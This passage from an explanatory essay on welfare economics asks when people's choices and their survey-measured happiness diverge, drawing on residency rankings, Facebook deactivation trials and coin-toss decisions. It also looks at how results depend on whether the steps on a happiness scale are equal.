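Judging by their choices, students would give up about 1.6 points of social life for one more point of prestige. An analyst using their expected life satisfaction would infer only about a quarter of a point. Suppose a hospital could either raise its prestige by ten points or give its trainees enough free evenings to improve their social lives by ten points. Judging by their choices, students would prefer the prestige, even though the evenings would raise their scores more on all three well-being measures.

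To compare the measures overall, the researchers divided each figure by the average size of the figures in its column. The median difference from the choice column was 63% for the ladder, 73% for life satisfaction and 99% for happiness. All three measures gave less weight than choices did to prestige and the partner's wishes, and more to social life and life seeming worthwhile.

Happiness might come last because a residency is partly an investment. Students work long hours now for a better career, and their happiness on a typical day of training doesn't include how happy they will be later. The researchers also asked how happy students expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. They combined these answers with expected happiness during the residency, using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. The median difference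 fell only to 87%, so expected happiness across all four periods was still further from choices than answers to a single question about life satisfaction during training.

A better explanation is that questions about life as a whole prompt people to consider more of what they care about. Location mattered as much for expected life satisfaction as for choice, but much less for happiness on a typical day. A student may well want to live near her parents without expecting to enjoy her shifts more.

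Even so, the well-being measures predicted fairly well which of two programmes a student preferred. Leaving out ties, the ladder was right 80% of the time, life satisfaction 77% and happiness 71%. This is possible because the weights matter only when each programme is better in some way. Any positive weights will favour a programme with both more prestige and a better social life, but the weights decide when one programme has ten more points of prestige and the other has ten more points of social life. Most policy questions involve this kind of trade-off, since few policies improve everything at once.

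Fewer than a fifth of the students the schools contacted completed the survey, and the results may not apply to other decisions. But the most obvious bias would make the gap look too small, because students who had just submitted a ranking may have persuaded themselves that they would be happiest at their first choice. Benjamin and his co-authors therefore treat the differences they found as a minimum.

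### Happiness against health, money and family

Even when people choose the option they expect to make them happiest, they may not be choosing it for the sake of happiness. They may want a job for other reasons and expect to be happy because they will have got what they wanted. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, compare this to asking people which of two lives would make them smile more. People would probably pick the life they prefer, but that would not show that their main goal is to smile.

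Their own survey avoids the problem by stating how happy each life is. They asked 6,437 people in the UK and 6,555 in the US to compare pairs of lives. In one pair, one person is satisfied with life but does not have enough money to get by, and the other has enough money but is not satisfied. Other pairs set life satisfaction, feeling happy or finding life worthwhile against physical health, family, career success or education.

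About 60% of the answers in each country favoured the life with higher subjective well-being, but the share depended heavily on the alternative. According to Adler and colleagues, 71% to 82% of British respondents chose well-being over career success, 57% to 67% chose it over having enough money, and only 29% to 43% chose it over good health. The figures depend on how bad each life sounds, and it is hard to say whether not feeling happy is as bad as being unable to get by. The results are better evidence that people care about several things than of how much happiness they would give up for any one of them.

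Feeling happy attracted more people than being satisfied with life. This may be compatible with the medical students' answers, although it seems to contradict them. Students who predicted their life satisfaction could consider their location and careers, which brought their predictions closer to their choices. Adler and colleagues fixed the other parts of each life in advance, so satisfaction could add only the feeling or judgement itself, which people may value less than feeling happy.

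### Could people raise their own scores?

In *Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being?*, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2015) instead asked people about the lives they already had. People should easily find ways to raise their well-being at the expense of other goals if it is only one of several, but they should find none if it sums up all their goals. Similarly, a shopper can always spend more on food by spending less on clothes, but if she has already chosen the basket she likes best, she cannot become more satisfied with the whole basket by swapping items.

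In the survey, 2,632 Americans each rated their life satisfaction, placed themselves on the ladder or answered four questions about recent feelings. They then tried to think of changes that would improve their answers, with a list of areas of life to help them. Between 65% and 78% thought of something, depending on the measure, but only about 36% said that any of the changes would be easy to make. Most of these people said they had wanted to make the change but had been held back, for example by lack of time, money or self-discipline. About 12% of the whole sample had decided against it because other goals mattered more (10.6% for life satisfaction, 11.7% for the ladder and 13.3% for feelings).

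Fleurbaey and Schwandt conclude that close to 90% of people seek to maximise their subjective well-being. They acknowledge that this is an upper limit, since some people may lack imagination, and others may have different goals that happen to lead to the same life. The 90% also includes everyone who could not think of an easy change. Among those who could, about a third turned it down in favour of another goal. This sizeable share fits better with the findings from hypothetical choices than the 90% figure does.

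The people who turned down a change most often mentioned their families, followed by their jobs and finances. About 16% of people under 40 gave up some well-being for other goals, compared with 6% to 8% of those over 60, who may have fewer children to raise and less reason to invest in a career. In a summary, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016) add that people who seek to maximise their well-being report lower well-being than those who do not. They attribute this partly to a lack of opportunities. Unemployed people, for example, were unlikely to say they were giving up well-being for something else, perhaps because they had little chance to.

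### Three explanations of the gap

One explanation is that people want things other than their own well-being. This fits the students who chose a residency for their partner's sake and the parents who put their families first. It also fits the comparisons between lives, where many people turned down a life described to them as happier. In a small follow-up to the 2012 study, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to choose between a world in which women have gained political and economic freedoms and one in which they have not. More students chose the freedoms despite expecting to be happier without them than rejected the freedoms despite expecting to be happier with them. If people value freedom for its own sake, this may help explain how American women could be better off than in the 1970s while reporting less happiness.

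Another explanation is that people sometimes choose badly even when their forecasts are right. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his collaborators argue that people give too much weight to things that seem rational to care about, such as pay, and too little to how they expect to feel. Some of the evidence supports this. In one scenario, respondents on their way to a concert saw a lorry hit a parked car and drive off. Of the Denver patients, 12% expected to be happier if they stopped to report it but chose the concert, and 7% did the opposite. The people who could not stick to changes they wanted to make also seem to have acted against their own aims.

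Mistakes are a less convincing explanation of the medical students' rankings, because the students had months to decide and plenty of advice. Adler and colleagues asked respondents both which life was better and which they would choose. In the UK, 61% of answers to the first question and 60% to the second favoured the life with higher well-being. So most people who chose a less happy life probably thought it was the better one, though they could still be wrong. The highest earners were about ten percentage points less likely than the lowest earners to choose the happier life. *Would you choose to be happy*, a summary from the London School of Economics, speculates that rich people pretend happiness doesn't matter because money has not made them as happy as they hoped. But people who care more about money may just be more likely to become rich.

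Survey questions may also leave out part of what people count as their own well-being. Fleurbaey and Schwandt argue that people make up a score when an interviewer asks for it and don't go through life trying to raise it. The score reflects many of the things they care about, but perhaps with different weights. On this account, a student might think that a good career makes her life go better for her but not think of it when she rates her happiness. This would explain why life satisfaction matches people's choices more closely than happiness does in both studies by Benjamin and his co-authors.

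So far, better questions have not closed the gap, which suggests that the questions are not the whole problem. Combining the medical students' answers about happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder reduced the median difference only to 58%, even with the weights that best predicted their choices. Benjamin and colleagues also tested two new questions designed to capture more of what matters to people, but neither predicted choices better than the existing ones. A longer list of questions might predict choices better, but at some point it would measure everything people want, whether or not it benefits them.

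The first explanation therefore seems to account for most of the gap in important decisions, at least where family is involved. Prestige is harder to classify, because a student who gives up her evenings for a famous hospital would give the same ranking whether she wanted prestige for its own sake, thought of it as part of a good life or overvalued it.

### What the gap does to money values

Suppose a survey shows that living on a quieter street adds as much to people's satisfaction as an extra $10,000 a year. If money counts for twice as much in their choices as in their satisfaction, and quiet counts the same in both, they would pay only $5,000 a year to live there. People in the 2012 study consistently gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their well-being, so Benjamin and colleagues warn that dollar values based on satisfaction surveys are likely to be higher than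 those based on real choices.

The UK Treasury's figures for flooding fit this pattern, since they were higher when they came from satisfaction data than from stated preferences, but there are other possible explanations. The evidence about money comes only from hypothetical choices. The medical students' choices provided no such evidence, because a doctor's income depends mainly on specialty and hardly varied between the programmes each student was considering.

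Surveys measure the well-being people report after a choice, not the well-being they predicted. Errors in prediction could cancel out the bias if people got more satisfaction from money than they expected, but Benjamin and his co-authors see no good reason to expect this. They cite a study of student housing in which social life affected people's happiness even more than they had predicted. Social life already had more weight in the medical students' predictions than in their choices, so errors like this would widen the gap.

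Whether $10,000 is too high a value for the quieter street depends on why it differs from the $5,000 people would pay. If they want money for purposes that matter to them, such as helping their children, $10,000 overstates what they would give up for quiet. If they overvalue money by mistake, $10,000 may be closer than $5,000 to how much the quiet benefits them.

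## When choices and measured well-being give different answers

The quieter street was a made-up example, but researchers have valued a few real things using both people's choices and their measured well-being. Social media is the best-studied case, because researchers can pay people to stop using it and measure how much money they require and how they feel afterwards.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

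Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a trial in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They asked Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group to do it. The median user wanted about $100. If choices show what benefits people, four weeks of Facebook are worth about $100 to that user, and losing access without payment would make her worse off. But the people who deactivated their accounts reported higher subjective well-being than the control group, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

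A second trial, run with Facebook's owner, Meta, took place before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had said they would deactivate for $25 a week. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study. After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

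Staying off Facebook for the extra five weeks improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations. The figure for Instagram was 0.041, which is not statistically significant after adjusting for the many other outcomes the researchers tested. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and psychological programmes such as cognitive behavioural therapy have an average effect more than four times as large.

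The conflict between the two valuations is still large. Participants were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, so their choices imply a loss of at most $25 a week. In the same sample, people earning $50,000 to $100,000 scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on well-being than otherwise similar people earning less than $50,000. If the two groups' incomes differ by $40,000 on average, and money causes the whole difference in well-being, then an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations is worth $15,000 a year, or nearly $300 a week. This figure is probably much too high, because estimates of income's effect on well-being are often too low. But even a fifth of it would be a gain of almost $60 a week, whereas the choices imply a loss.

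### Why the asking price could still be right

Users may ask for money to give up Facebook because they would miss the habit, as with the drug in Parfit's example, and not because Facebook benefits them. After the 2018 trial, people who had left used Facebook less and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may therefore overstate how much users benefit. The measures would do so for a user who discovered that she was better off without Facebook. But people may also lose interest in something that was good for them, as someone might after missing choir practice for a month.

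Facebook also gives people things they may want for reasons other than their mood, such as photographs of a nephew or news of a funeral. The people who left in 2018 knew less about current events, a loss that questions about happiness and anxiety would not measure. The payment a user would require to leave depends on what her friends do. If they all arrange their parties on Facebook, she might want $100 to leave alone but be glad if everyone left at once. Both trials paid individuals to leave while most of their friends stayed, so they did not test what would happen if everyone left.

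Even a careful user could easily misjudge an effect this small. A standard formula gives the number of people a simple trial needs in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations:

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

Detecting an effect of 0.06 takes a sample of about 4,400, so no user could detect it by comparing her own good and bad weeks. The price she asks is therefore weak evidence about her mood, though it may be good evidence of how much she values the photographs.

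The people who take part are also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 trial, and fewer than 1% completed it. The trial excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week. A user who would want $500 might depend on Facebook to talk to her sister abroad, and the trial doesn't show how she would feel without it. It would be a mistake to compare her high price with the improved mood of people who were willing to leave for much less, some of whom may have wanted to quit anyway.

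Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but tracking data from participants' phones showed that about three-quarters of this time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes, all of which went to other apps. The trial therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with apps like TikTok and YouTube, rather than with time among friends.

### Tossing a coin over a major decision

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) studied much bigger decisions. In 2013, he launched a website where undecided people tossed a virtual coin, with one side meaning they should make a change and the other meaning they should leave things as they were. They tossed it more than 22,000 times in about a year. The most common important question was whether to quit a job, followed by whether to break up with a partner. Two and six months later, Levitt asked participants what they had done and how happy they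 were on a scale from 1 to 10.

Among people who tossed a coin over an important decision, those who got heads (change) were about 0.24 points happier after six months than those who got tails. People who let a coin decide presumably think the two options are about equally good. If they were right, those who got heads should have been no happier on average than the others.

Most people did not simply obey the coin. Heads raised the share who made an important change by only 11.2 percentage points. If the coin affected happiness only through what people did, the whole difference must come from this small group:

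effect of making a change = 0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

This is more than four times the fall in life satisfaction when a British worker becomes unemployed, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a scale from 1 to 10, and its interval runs from 0.7 to 9.7. Important changes had no clear effect on happiness after two months, and minor ones, such as getting a tattoo, had no clear effect at either time.

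Many participants never replied to the follow-up surveys, which could distort the results if happy people were more likely to reply. About 30% had named a friend or relative whom Levitt could also survey, so he could often find out about people who did not reply. Among those whose friends rated them happier than average at six months, 83% of those who had made an important change replied, compared with 68% of those who had not. Levitt calculates that this makes the happiness gap in a simple comparison of the two groups look about 20% larger than it is.

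The estimate of 2.15 comes from comparing heads with tails, so selective replies would inflate it if happiness raised the reply rate more after heads than after tails. Levitt found no sign of this. Among the happier people, 77% replied after heads and 75% after tails. Among the less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%.

However, a small bias could produce a difference of 0.24 points. This would happen if, for example, 6% of the people who got heads were four points less happy than the rest and did not reply, while everyone who got tails replied. Levitt's check covers only people whose friends replied, and might miss a bias this small. He could not confirm the result with friends' ratings of participants' happiness either, because the estimates based on them were too imprecise. Selective reporting could therefore explain some or all of the effect, though there is no direct evidence that it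 does.

In the published version, Levitt also reports that people whom the coin told to change were more likely to say later that they had decided correctly and would do the same again. If we trust the replies, they and the happiness scores together are better evidence than the scores alone that people had been too cautious when they hesitated. Some may have hesitated for someone else's sake, though, and nobody asked the partners they left how happy they were.

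These results apply to people who were torn about a decision, most of them young, male and highly educated. They provide little evidence about Ruth, who was not torn, since she would have taken her new job even if it had paid $10,000 a year less.

### Income against free time

Levitt's participants could only choose whether to make a change, but people can work more or fewer hours. Economists can therefore compare the weight people give to income and free time when choosing a job with how much each adds to their reported well-being. *Back to Bentham, Should We?* (Akay, Bargain and Jara, 2017) makes this comparison for members of the British Household Panel Survey and finds that the two sets of weights are strikingly similar on average.

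In a later article, *Experienced versus decision utility* (Akay, Bargain and Jara, 2023), the same economists measure the conflict for each person as the difference between the hours she works and the hours that would maximise her well-being. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose Tom has 112 waking hours a week, earns a fixed hourly wage and pays no tax, and that survey data give this equation for people like him:

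life satisfaction = a + 0.2 × ln(income) + 0.5 × ln(free time)

If he works h hours, he has 112 − h hours of free time. His satisfaction is highest when one more hour of work would add as much through income as it takes away through lost free time:

0.2 ÷ h = 0.5 ÷ (112 − h), so h = 32

Tom works 40 hours, 8 more than would maximize his satisfaction according to the equation. If he chose those hours freely, the weight he gives income relative to free time must be 40 ÷ 72, or about 0.56. In the satisfaction equation, that weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, so the weight implied by his choice is about 40% higher.

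But perhaps Tom's employer offers only full-time work. In that case he never turned down a 32-hour week, and his hours don't show that he prefers the extra money. Akay and colleagues find that constraints like this can explain more than half of the deviations. About three-quarters of people work hours consistent with maximising their well-being. This doesn't show that they do maximise it, because an imprecise estimate of someone's best hours is consistent with many different working weeks.

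The average agreement is still notable, since people in the hypothetical scenarios gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Real jobs may make people think harder about the hours than hypothetical ones do. The satisfaction estimates are also uncertain, because people who choose long hours may differ in temperament from those who don't. In the earlier paper, Akay and colleagues link the remaining differences in some groups to poor health, limited job options, high aspirations and the "focusing illusion", the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about.

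Ruth's employer offered her the extra pay and the ten extra hours together. Her choice shows that she preferred the package to her old job, but not that she wanted to work that much. A part-time version of the same job might have suited her better by every measure.

### When to trust the survey and when to trust the choice

Repeated choices are not always as reliable as evidence of what benefits someone as the choices people make in a weekly grocery shop. Checking an app gives Ruth something straight away, such as a joke or a message, but any harm to her mood builds up over weeks and is too small for her to notice, so she could check it thousands of times without learning that it makes her feel slightly worse.

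A survey is most useful in a case like this, where people repeat a choice out of habit and a large randomised trial can measure its effect on them. Cigarettes are an obvious candidate, and AI chatbots may be another. There is more reason to trust the survey if people value the thing less after a break or say they are glad they stopped. Without a trial, the survey has much less of an advantage. Allcott and colleagues compared their results with estimates from the usual non-experimental methods, such as following the same users over time, and found that those estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

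Choices are better evidence when people want something that their own well-being scores don't measure. A grandmother might find Facebook irritating but stay on it because her grandchildren like to send her pictures. If she left, her mood might improve, but a survey of her well-being would not count the children's disappointment. She considers their disappointment when she chooses, so her choice is a better guide to whether she should stay, though not necessarily to what benefits her.

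Choices are also better evidence about benefits as small as the Treasury's trip to the cinema. Suppose Ruth's old salary of $60,000 was her only income and she paid $10 a month for a music subscription. If the coefficient on log income is 0.5, something worth $120 a year to her should add about 0.001 points to her life satisfaction. If scores on the 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of about 2 points, that is an effect of 0.0005 standard deviations. By the formula above, a trial would need more than 60 million people in each group to detect it. A survey of a few thousand subscribers that found no benefit would therefore be no reason to think they were wasting their money. Their decision to keep paying is better evidence, at least if they remember that they have the subscription.

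Long projects are harder to judge because the survey may come too early. In Levitt's study, going back to school had almost no estimated effect on happiness after six months, with a very wide margin of error. Many of those who went back would still have been studying and could not yet have started the career they wanted. A later survey could pick up some of the career's benefits. Until then, their choice at least reflects the career they expect, even if they are too optimistic about it. The same is true of Ruth's choice if she took the job partly for what it might lead to in ten years.

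## Are the steps on a happiness scale equal?

When Levitt estimates that a major change made people about two points happier, he treats a rise from 3 to 5 as equal to a rise from 7 to 9. Economists who average happiness answers nearly always make this assumption, and their results can depend heavily on it.

Two people in group A both answer 5. In group B, one person answers 2 and the other answers 7. If the steps on the scale are equal, group A is happier on average, 5 against 4.5. But suppose a person's true happiness is the square of her answer, so that each step up the scale is bigger than the one before. Group A's average is then 25 and group B's is (4 + 49) ÷ 2 = 26.5, so group B is happier. We cannot tell from the answers which assumption is right, because both fit them.

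A person's reporting function is the rule she uses to turn an inner state into a number. Everyone in the example has the same one. In reality people may also use the scale differently from one another, but unequal steps would cause problems even if everyone used it the same way.

### Bond and Lang's result

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that almost every comparison of average happiness has this weakness. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019, consider surveys that offer only a few answers. Each answer covers a range. A person calls herself "very happy" if her happiness is above some cutoff, but we don't learn how far above. One of their examples has these results:

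| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. To estimate the averages, Bond and Lang assume that happiness in each group follows a bell-shaped curve, and they set the two cutoffs at 0 and 1. The average is then 0.50 for A and 0.61 for B. But B's curve is wider, so B has more people at both extremes. Among the least happy 14% of each group, B's members are less happy than A's.

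An analyst can stretch the bottom of the scale so that each unit of misery counts for more. The people concerned would still answer "not too happy", but B's average would fall faster than A's. With enough stretching, B falls behind A, though in this example units at the bottom would have to count roughly 14 times as much as the rest. Bond and Lang prove that some reading of this kind exists, but that doesn't show it is believable.

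Their proof assumes that happiness has no upper or lower limit, that both groups use the same cutoffs, and that the two curves have the same basic shape and differ only in their centre and width. The curves then cross unless their widths are exactly equal, which we can't establish from any sample. If we assume nothing about the shape, we can be sure of even fewer comparisons. With three possible answers, we can be sure that group A is happier than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one.

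Ordered probit, a standard statistical method, may seem to avoid the problem because it uses only the order of the answers. It estimates where the cutoffs fall on a bell curve. But choosing a bell curve is already a decision about the size of the steps. If happiness follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, an analyst could equally well measure it by exp(c × happiness), where c is any positive number. This gives a lopsided curve that fits the answers just as well, and its average is

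exp(cm + c²s²/2)

The width of the original curve now affects the average. Suppose one group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The first group is happier on the bell curve. If c is 1, the averages become about 2.06 and 2.11, and the second group is happier. When the group with the higher mean also has the wider curve, a curve lopsided in the other direction can reverse the order. The textbook version of ordered probit rules out these reversals by assuming that every group's curve has the same width.

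In a 2018 appendix to the journal article, Bond and Lang applied this reasoning to nine well-known findings, including that happiness follows a U-shape over people's lives, that disability reduces it, and that American women have become less happy since the 1970s. They found that none of these holds without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. In every case, they also rejected the hypothesis that the groups' distributions of happiness were equally wide.

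Easterlin found that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. In Bond and Lang's analysis, average happiness fell slightly as income per person rose. This relationship becomes positive if the distribution of happiness has a long tail of very unhappy people, even if it is less skewed than the distribution of American incomes. But for the positive relationship to be statistically significant at the 5% level, happiness would have to be more skewed than American wealth.

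Bond and Lang accept some evidence about how people feel. They agree that Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods, reduced symptoms of depression, but they doubt whether it raised average happiness.

Bond and Lang also think that happiness can only be ranked. The economist Andrew Oswald had people rate their own height from 0 to 10, and their ratings rose roughly in line with their actual height. Bond and Lang reply that everyone agrees how to measure height, whereas with happiness it is as if we could not agree whether to use centimetres or their logarithm. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* treats whether feelings come in amounts as a separate question from how people fill in surveys. If pain did not come in amounts, it would make no sense to say that an injection will hurt one person as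 much as another. People make such comparisons all the time, and anyone who adds up WELLBYs has to assume that they make sense.

### When a result can reverse

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) show in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that changing the numbers assigned to the answers can reverse an effect only if the effect goes in different directions at different points on the scale. To test for this, they split the scale at each step and compare how many people are at or below the split. The table does this for groups A and B, leaving out the steps where the groups do not differ.

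| Step | Share of A at or below the lower number | Share of B at or below the lower number | Size of step if all are equal | Size of step if happiness is the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 50% | 1 | 7 |
| 4 to 5 | 0% | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 5 to 6 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 11 |
| 6 to 7 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 13 |

The first three rows favour A, because fewer of its members are at the lower level or below. The last two favour B. To find A's lead, we multiply the difference between the shares by the size of each step and add up the results:

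equal steps: 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

squared: 0.5 × 21 − 0.5 × 24 = −1.5

These match the averages we started with. If A had done better in every row, no choice of step sizes could have put B ahead. Researchers can run the same test on the effect of unemployment, for example. On a 0-to-10 scale, they estimate ten regressions, one for each split, and check whether unemployment makes low answers more likely in all of them.

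Easterlin's finding fails this test. As Americans grew richer, fewer of them said they were "very happy", but fewer also said they were "not too happy". If the two steps on this three-answer scale are equal, average happiness fell. It stayed the same if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is 2.11 times as big as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which is not hard to imagine, and it rose if the lower step is bigger still. But Kaiser and Vendrik found no spacing of the three answers that made this rise statistically significant, so they conclude that the data do not refute Easterlin. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables they tested.

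Bond and Lang's method can reverse results that pass this test, because it also allows for differences among people who give the same answer. For example, married people who answer 7 may be happier than single people who answer 7. Kaiser and Vendrik call these reversals speculative, since the surveys contain no information about such differences. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, looked for these differences by asking people for a whole number and then for their exact position within it. The whole numbers and the exact positions gave almost identical estimates of how age, income, unemployment and other characteristics relate to satisfaction. This is reassuring for a scale with eleven answers, but less so for one with three, where each answer covers a much wider range.

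In 2023, the economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed also using how long people take to answer. As Kaiser and Lepinteur explain, people tend to decide faster when they are further from a cutoff. Someone who hesitates before choosing "very happy" is probably just above the cutoff for that answer, while someone who chooses it at once is probably well above. Response times can therefore help researchers estimate how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, instead of assuming a bell curve. Some people may answer slowly because they read slowly, so researchers have to allow for other reasons for delay. The method cannot be used on older surveys that did not record response times.

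Other researchers compare medians instead of averages. If everyone in a group lines up from least to most happy, the median person is the one in the middle. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order, so if group A's median person is happier than group B's, she remains happier however the scale is stretched. But a median may not reflect a policy's benefits. If a treatment raises the most depressed tenth of a town from 2 to 5, the town's median stays the same. Medians also can't show how many WELLBYs the treatment produced, because that requires adding up everyone's gains.

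### How unequal the steps are

If some reading can reverse most results, what matters is how strange that reading has to be. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measure this with a number they call C. On a 0-to-10 scale there are ten steps, and each takes up some share of the distance from 0 to 10. They calculate

C = standard deviation of the steps ÷ largest possible standard deviation

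C is 0 if all ten steps are equal, and 1 if a single step accounts for the whole difference between the least and most satisfied people.

If happiness is the square of the answer, the steps take up 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19% of the scale. Their standard deviation is about 5.7 percentage points and the largest possible is 30, so C is about 0.19. Group A's lead over group B can disappear with much less distortion. It disappears if each of the two steps between 5 and 7 is 1.5 times as long as each of the three between 2 and 5, which gives a C of about 0.05 if the other steps are close to average.

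Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the UK and the US in April 2026 to find out what values of C are realistic. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number and moved the sliders to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them when they answered. The sliders started in random positions, so that people who wanted equal steps had to create them. Participants also had to reproduce an uneven pattern to show that they understood the task.

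The average C among the 883 people who passed the checks was 0.174, after correcting for those who had not moved the sliders as far as they meant to. About 36% said they had wanted the steps to be equal. Another third or so had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. Age, income and other characteristics explained hardly any of the variation.

People may never have thought about the distance between a 6 and a 7 until a researcher asked, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the result with other methods. In a separate survey, they told a randomly chosen group to treat the steps as equal and compared its answers with those of people not given that instruction. This gave a C of 0.12. They also repeated Oswald's experiment, which gave about 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. The methods gave fairly similar estimates of how unequal the steps are, but in the 2025 version they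 gave different results for which steps are larger.

Kaiser and Lepinteur treat an average C of about 0.20 as the highest plausible value. This limit may be too cautious, because if one person stretches the top of the scale and another the bottom, their distortions will partly cancel out in a large sample. But the slider task assumes that satisfaction comes in amounts people can place on a line, so anyone who thinks, as Bond and Lang do, that happiness can only be ranked won't find it persuasive.

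### Rechecking 73 papers

Kaiser and Lepinteur then collected papers on well-being published in the top 30 economics journals between 2010 and May 2025. They could reproduce 73 of them, with 28,522 estimates in total. The abstract's figure of more than 80 papers includes 16 others that use similar scales to measure things like trust and attitudes to risk. For each estimate, they looked for the least distorted reading of the scale that would change the result.

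| Change in the result | Plausible readings | Any reading that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|
| Any estimate changes sign | 25% | 60% |
| A significant main result loses significance | 15% | 24% |
| An insignificant main result becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

In the 2025 version, the limit for C was 0.15, so about 20% of estimates changed sign under a plausible reading.

The 25% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because four-fifths of the estimates are for background variables that the original papers did not report, and many were too close to zero for their sign to be reliable. Hardly any of the main results that were significant at the 5% level changed sign under a plausible reading. Results from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, were also harder to reverse than others. Well-being research is not unusually fragile either. In the five leading economics journals, some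 reading could reverse 41% of the estimates about well-being, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

Results that only just reach significance are much less secure. About 85% of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance under a plausible reading of the scale, whereas about 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stay significant at the 5% level under any reading. A large, well-designed study can therefore usually show whether something raises or lowers people's satisfaction, even if we know little about the size of the steps.

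### Why trade-offs are less secure

Comparing the sizes of two benefits is harder than showing that both are benefits. Suppose one programme raises a person's life satisfaction from 3 to 5 for a year, and another raises someone else's from 7 to 8 for a year. The first produces 2 WELLBYs and the second produces 1. If true satisfaction is the square of the answer, the gains are 16 and 15, which are almost equal. Both programmes help either way, but a government that paid twice as much for the first would be assuming that the steps on the scale are equal.

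The same problem affects comparisons with income, which analysts use to express changes in satisfaction in money. Kaiser and Lepinteur looked at nine studies that estimated the effects of both unemployment and the logarithm of household income. On average, the ratio of the two effects ranged from −2 to −5 under plausible readings of the scale, and from −1 to −10 under any reading. The 2025 version of their paper had reported a roughly tenfold range even for plausible readings, so the problem now looks smaller.

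The problem is still serious, because small changes in the ratio greatly change the amount of money. With a ratio of −2, a household would need about 7 times its income to make up for unemployment (e² ≈ 7.4). With a ratio of −5, it would need almost 150 times its income. Both figures are too high to believe, partly because the estimated effect of income is probably too small. But even with a better estimate of that effect, we would not know how far apart the steps are.

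Some ratios are more stable. Kaiser and Lepinteur also analysed Cantril ladder scores for 1.2 million Americans, using Gallup data from 2008 to 2017. Unemployed people had lower scores than otherwise similar people with jobs on any reading of the scale. If the steps are equal, an extra $226,000 a year would make up for unemployment for someone on the median income of $54,000. Under plausible readings, the figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. The ratio for having a partner was less stable, and was about twice as large at one end of the plausible range as at the other.

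The ratio of two effects is least stable when they occur at different points on the scale. If unemployment mostly turns 5s into 3s, while extra income mostly turns 7s into 8s, the ratio depends on how the distance from 3 to 5 compares with the distance from 7 to 8. If both mostly affect people around 5, stretching the scale will change both effects in much the same way. Kaiser and Vendrik show that the ratio must lie between the lowest and highest ratios found at the separate splits, provided the denominator (here, the effect of income) has the same sign at every split. An analyst can therefore report a range, although it may be too wide to be useful.

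Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that researchers routinely publish the smallest C that would reverse each main result and the plausible range for any trade-off. They provide free software for this. Readers could then see whether a disagreement between a survey and people's choices depends on the spacing of the scale.

According to his satisfaction equation, Tom works eight hours a week more than would maximise his satisfaction. His choice and the equation would no longer conflict if unequal steps on the scale had led the equation to understate the weight of income relative to free time by about 28%. Kaiser and Lepinteur did not test income against free time, but plausible assumptions about the spacing of the steps changed some of the ratios they did test by much more than that. An official would therefore need better evidence than this equation to tell Tom that he works too much.

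The main finding of the Facebook trials, that people felt better after leaving although they had wanted money to leave, depends less on the spacing of the scale. Researchers need only the sign of the effect on mood, which they can check by splitting the scale. They would need a ratio to claim that leaving was worth $60 or $300 a week.

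## Do people use happiness scales in the same way?

Even if every step on a happiness scale were the same size, Ruth's 7 might not mean the same as someone else's. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Dev are equally satisfied with their lives, at a level that most people would call 6. Ruth tends to answer a point higher than most people and Dev a point lower, so she says 7 and he says 5. A researcher would wrongly conclude that Ruth is two points more satisfied than Dev. If Dev were instead two points more satisfied than Ruth, they would both say 7, and the researcher would miss the difference.

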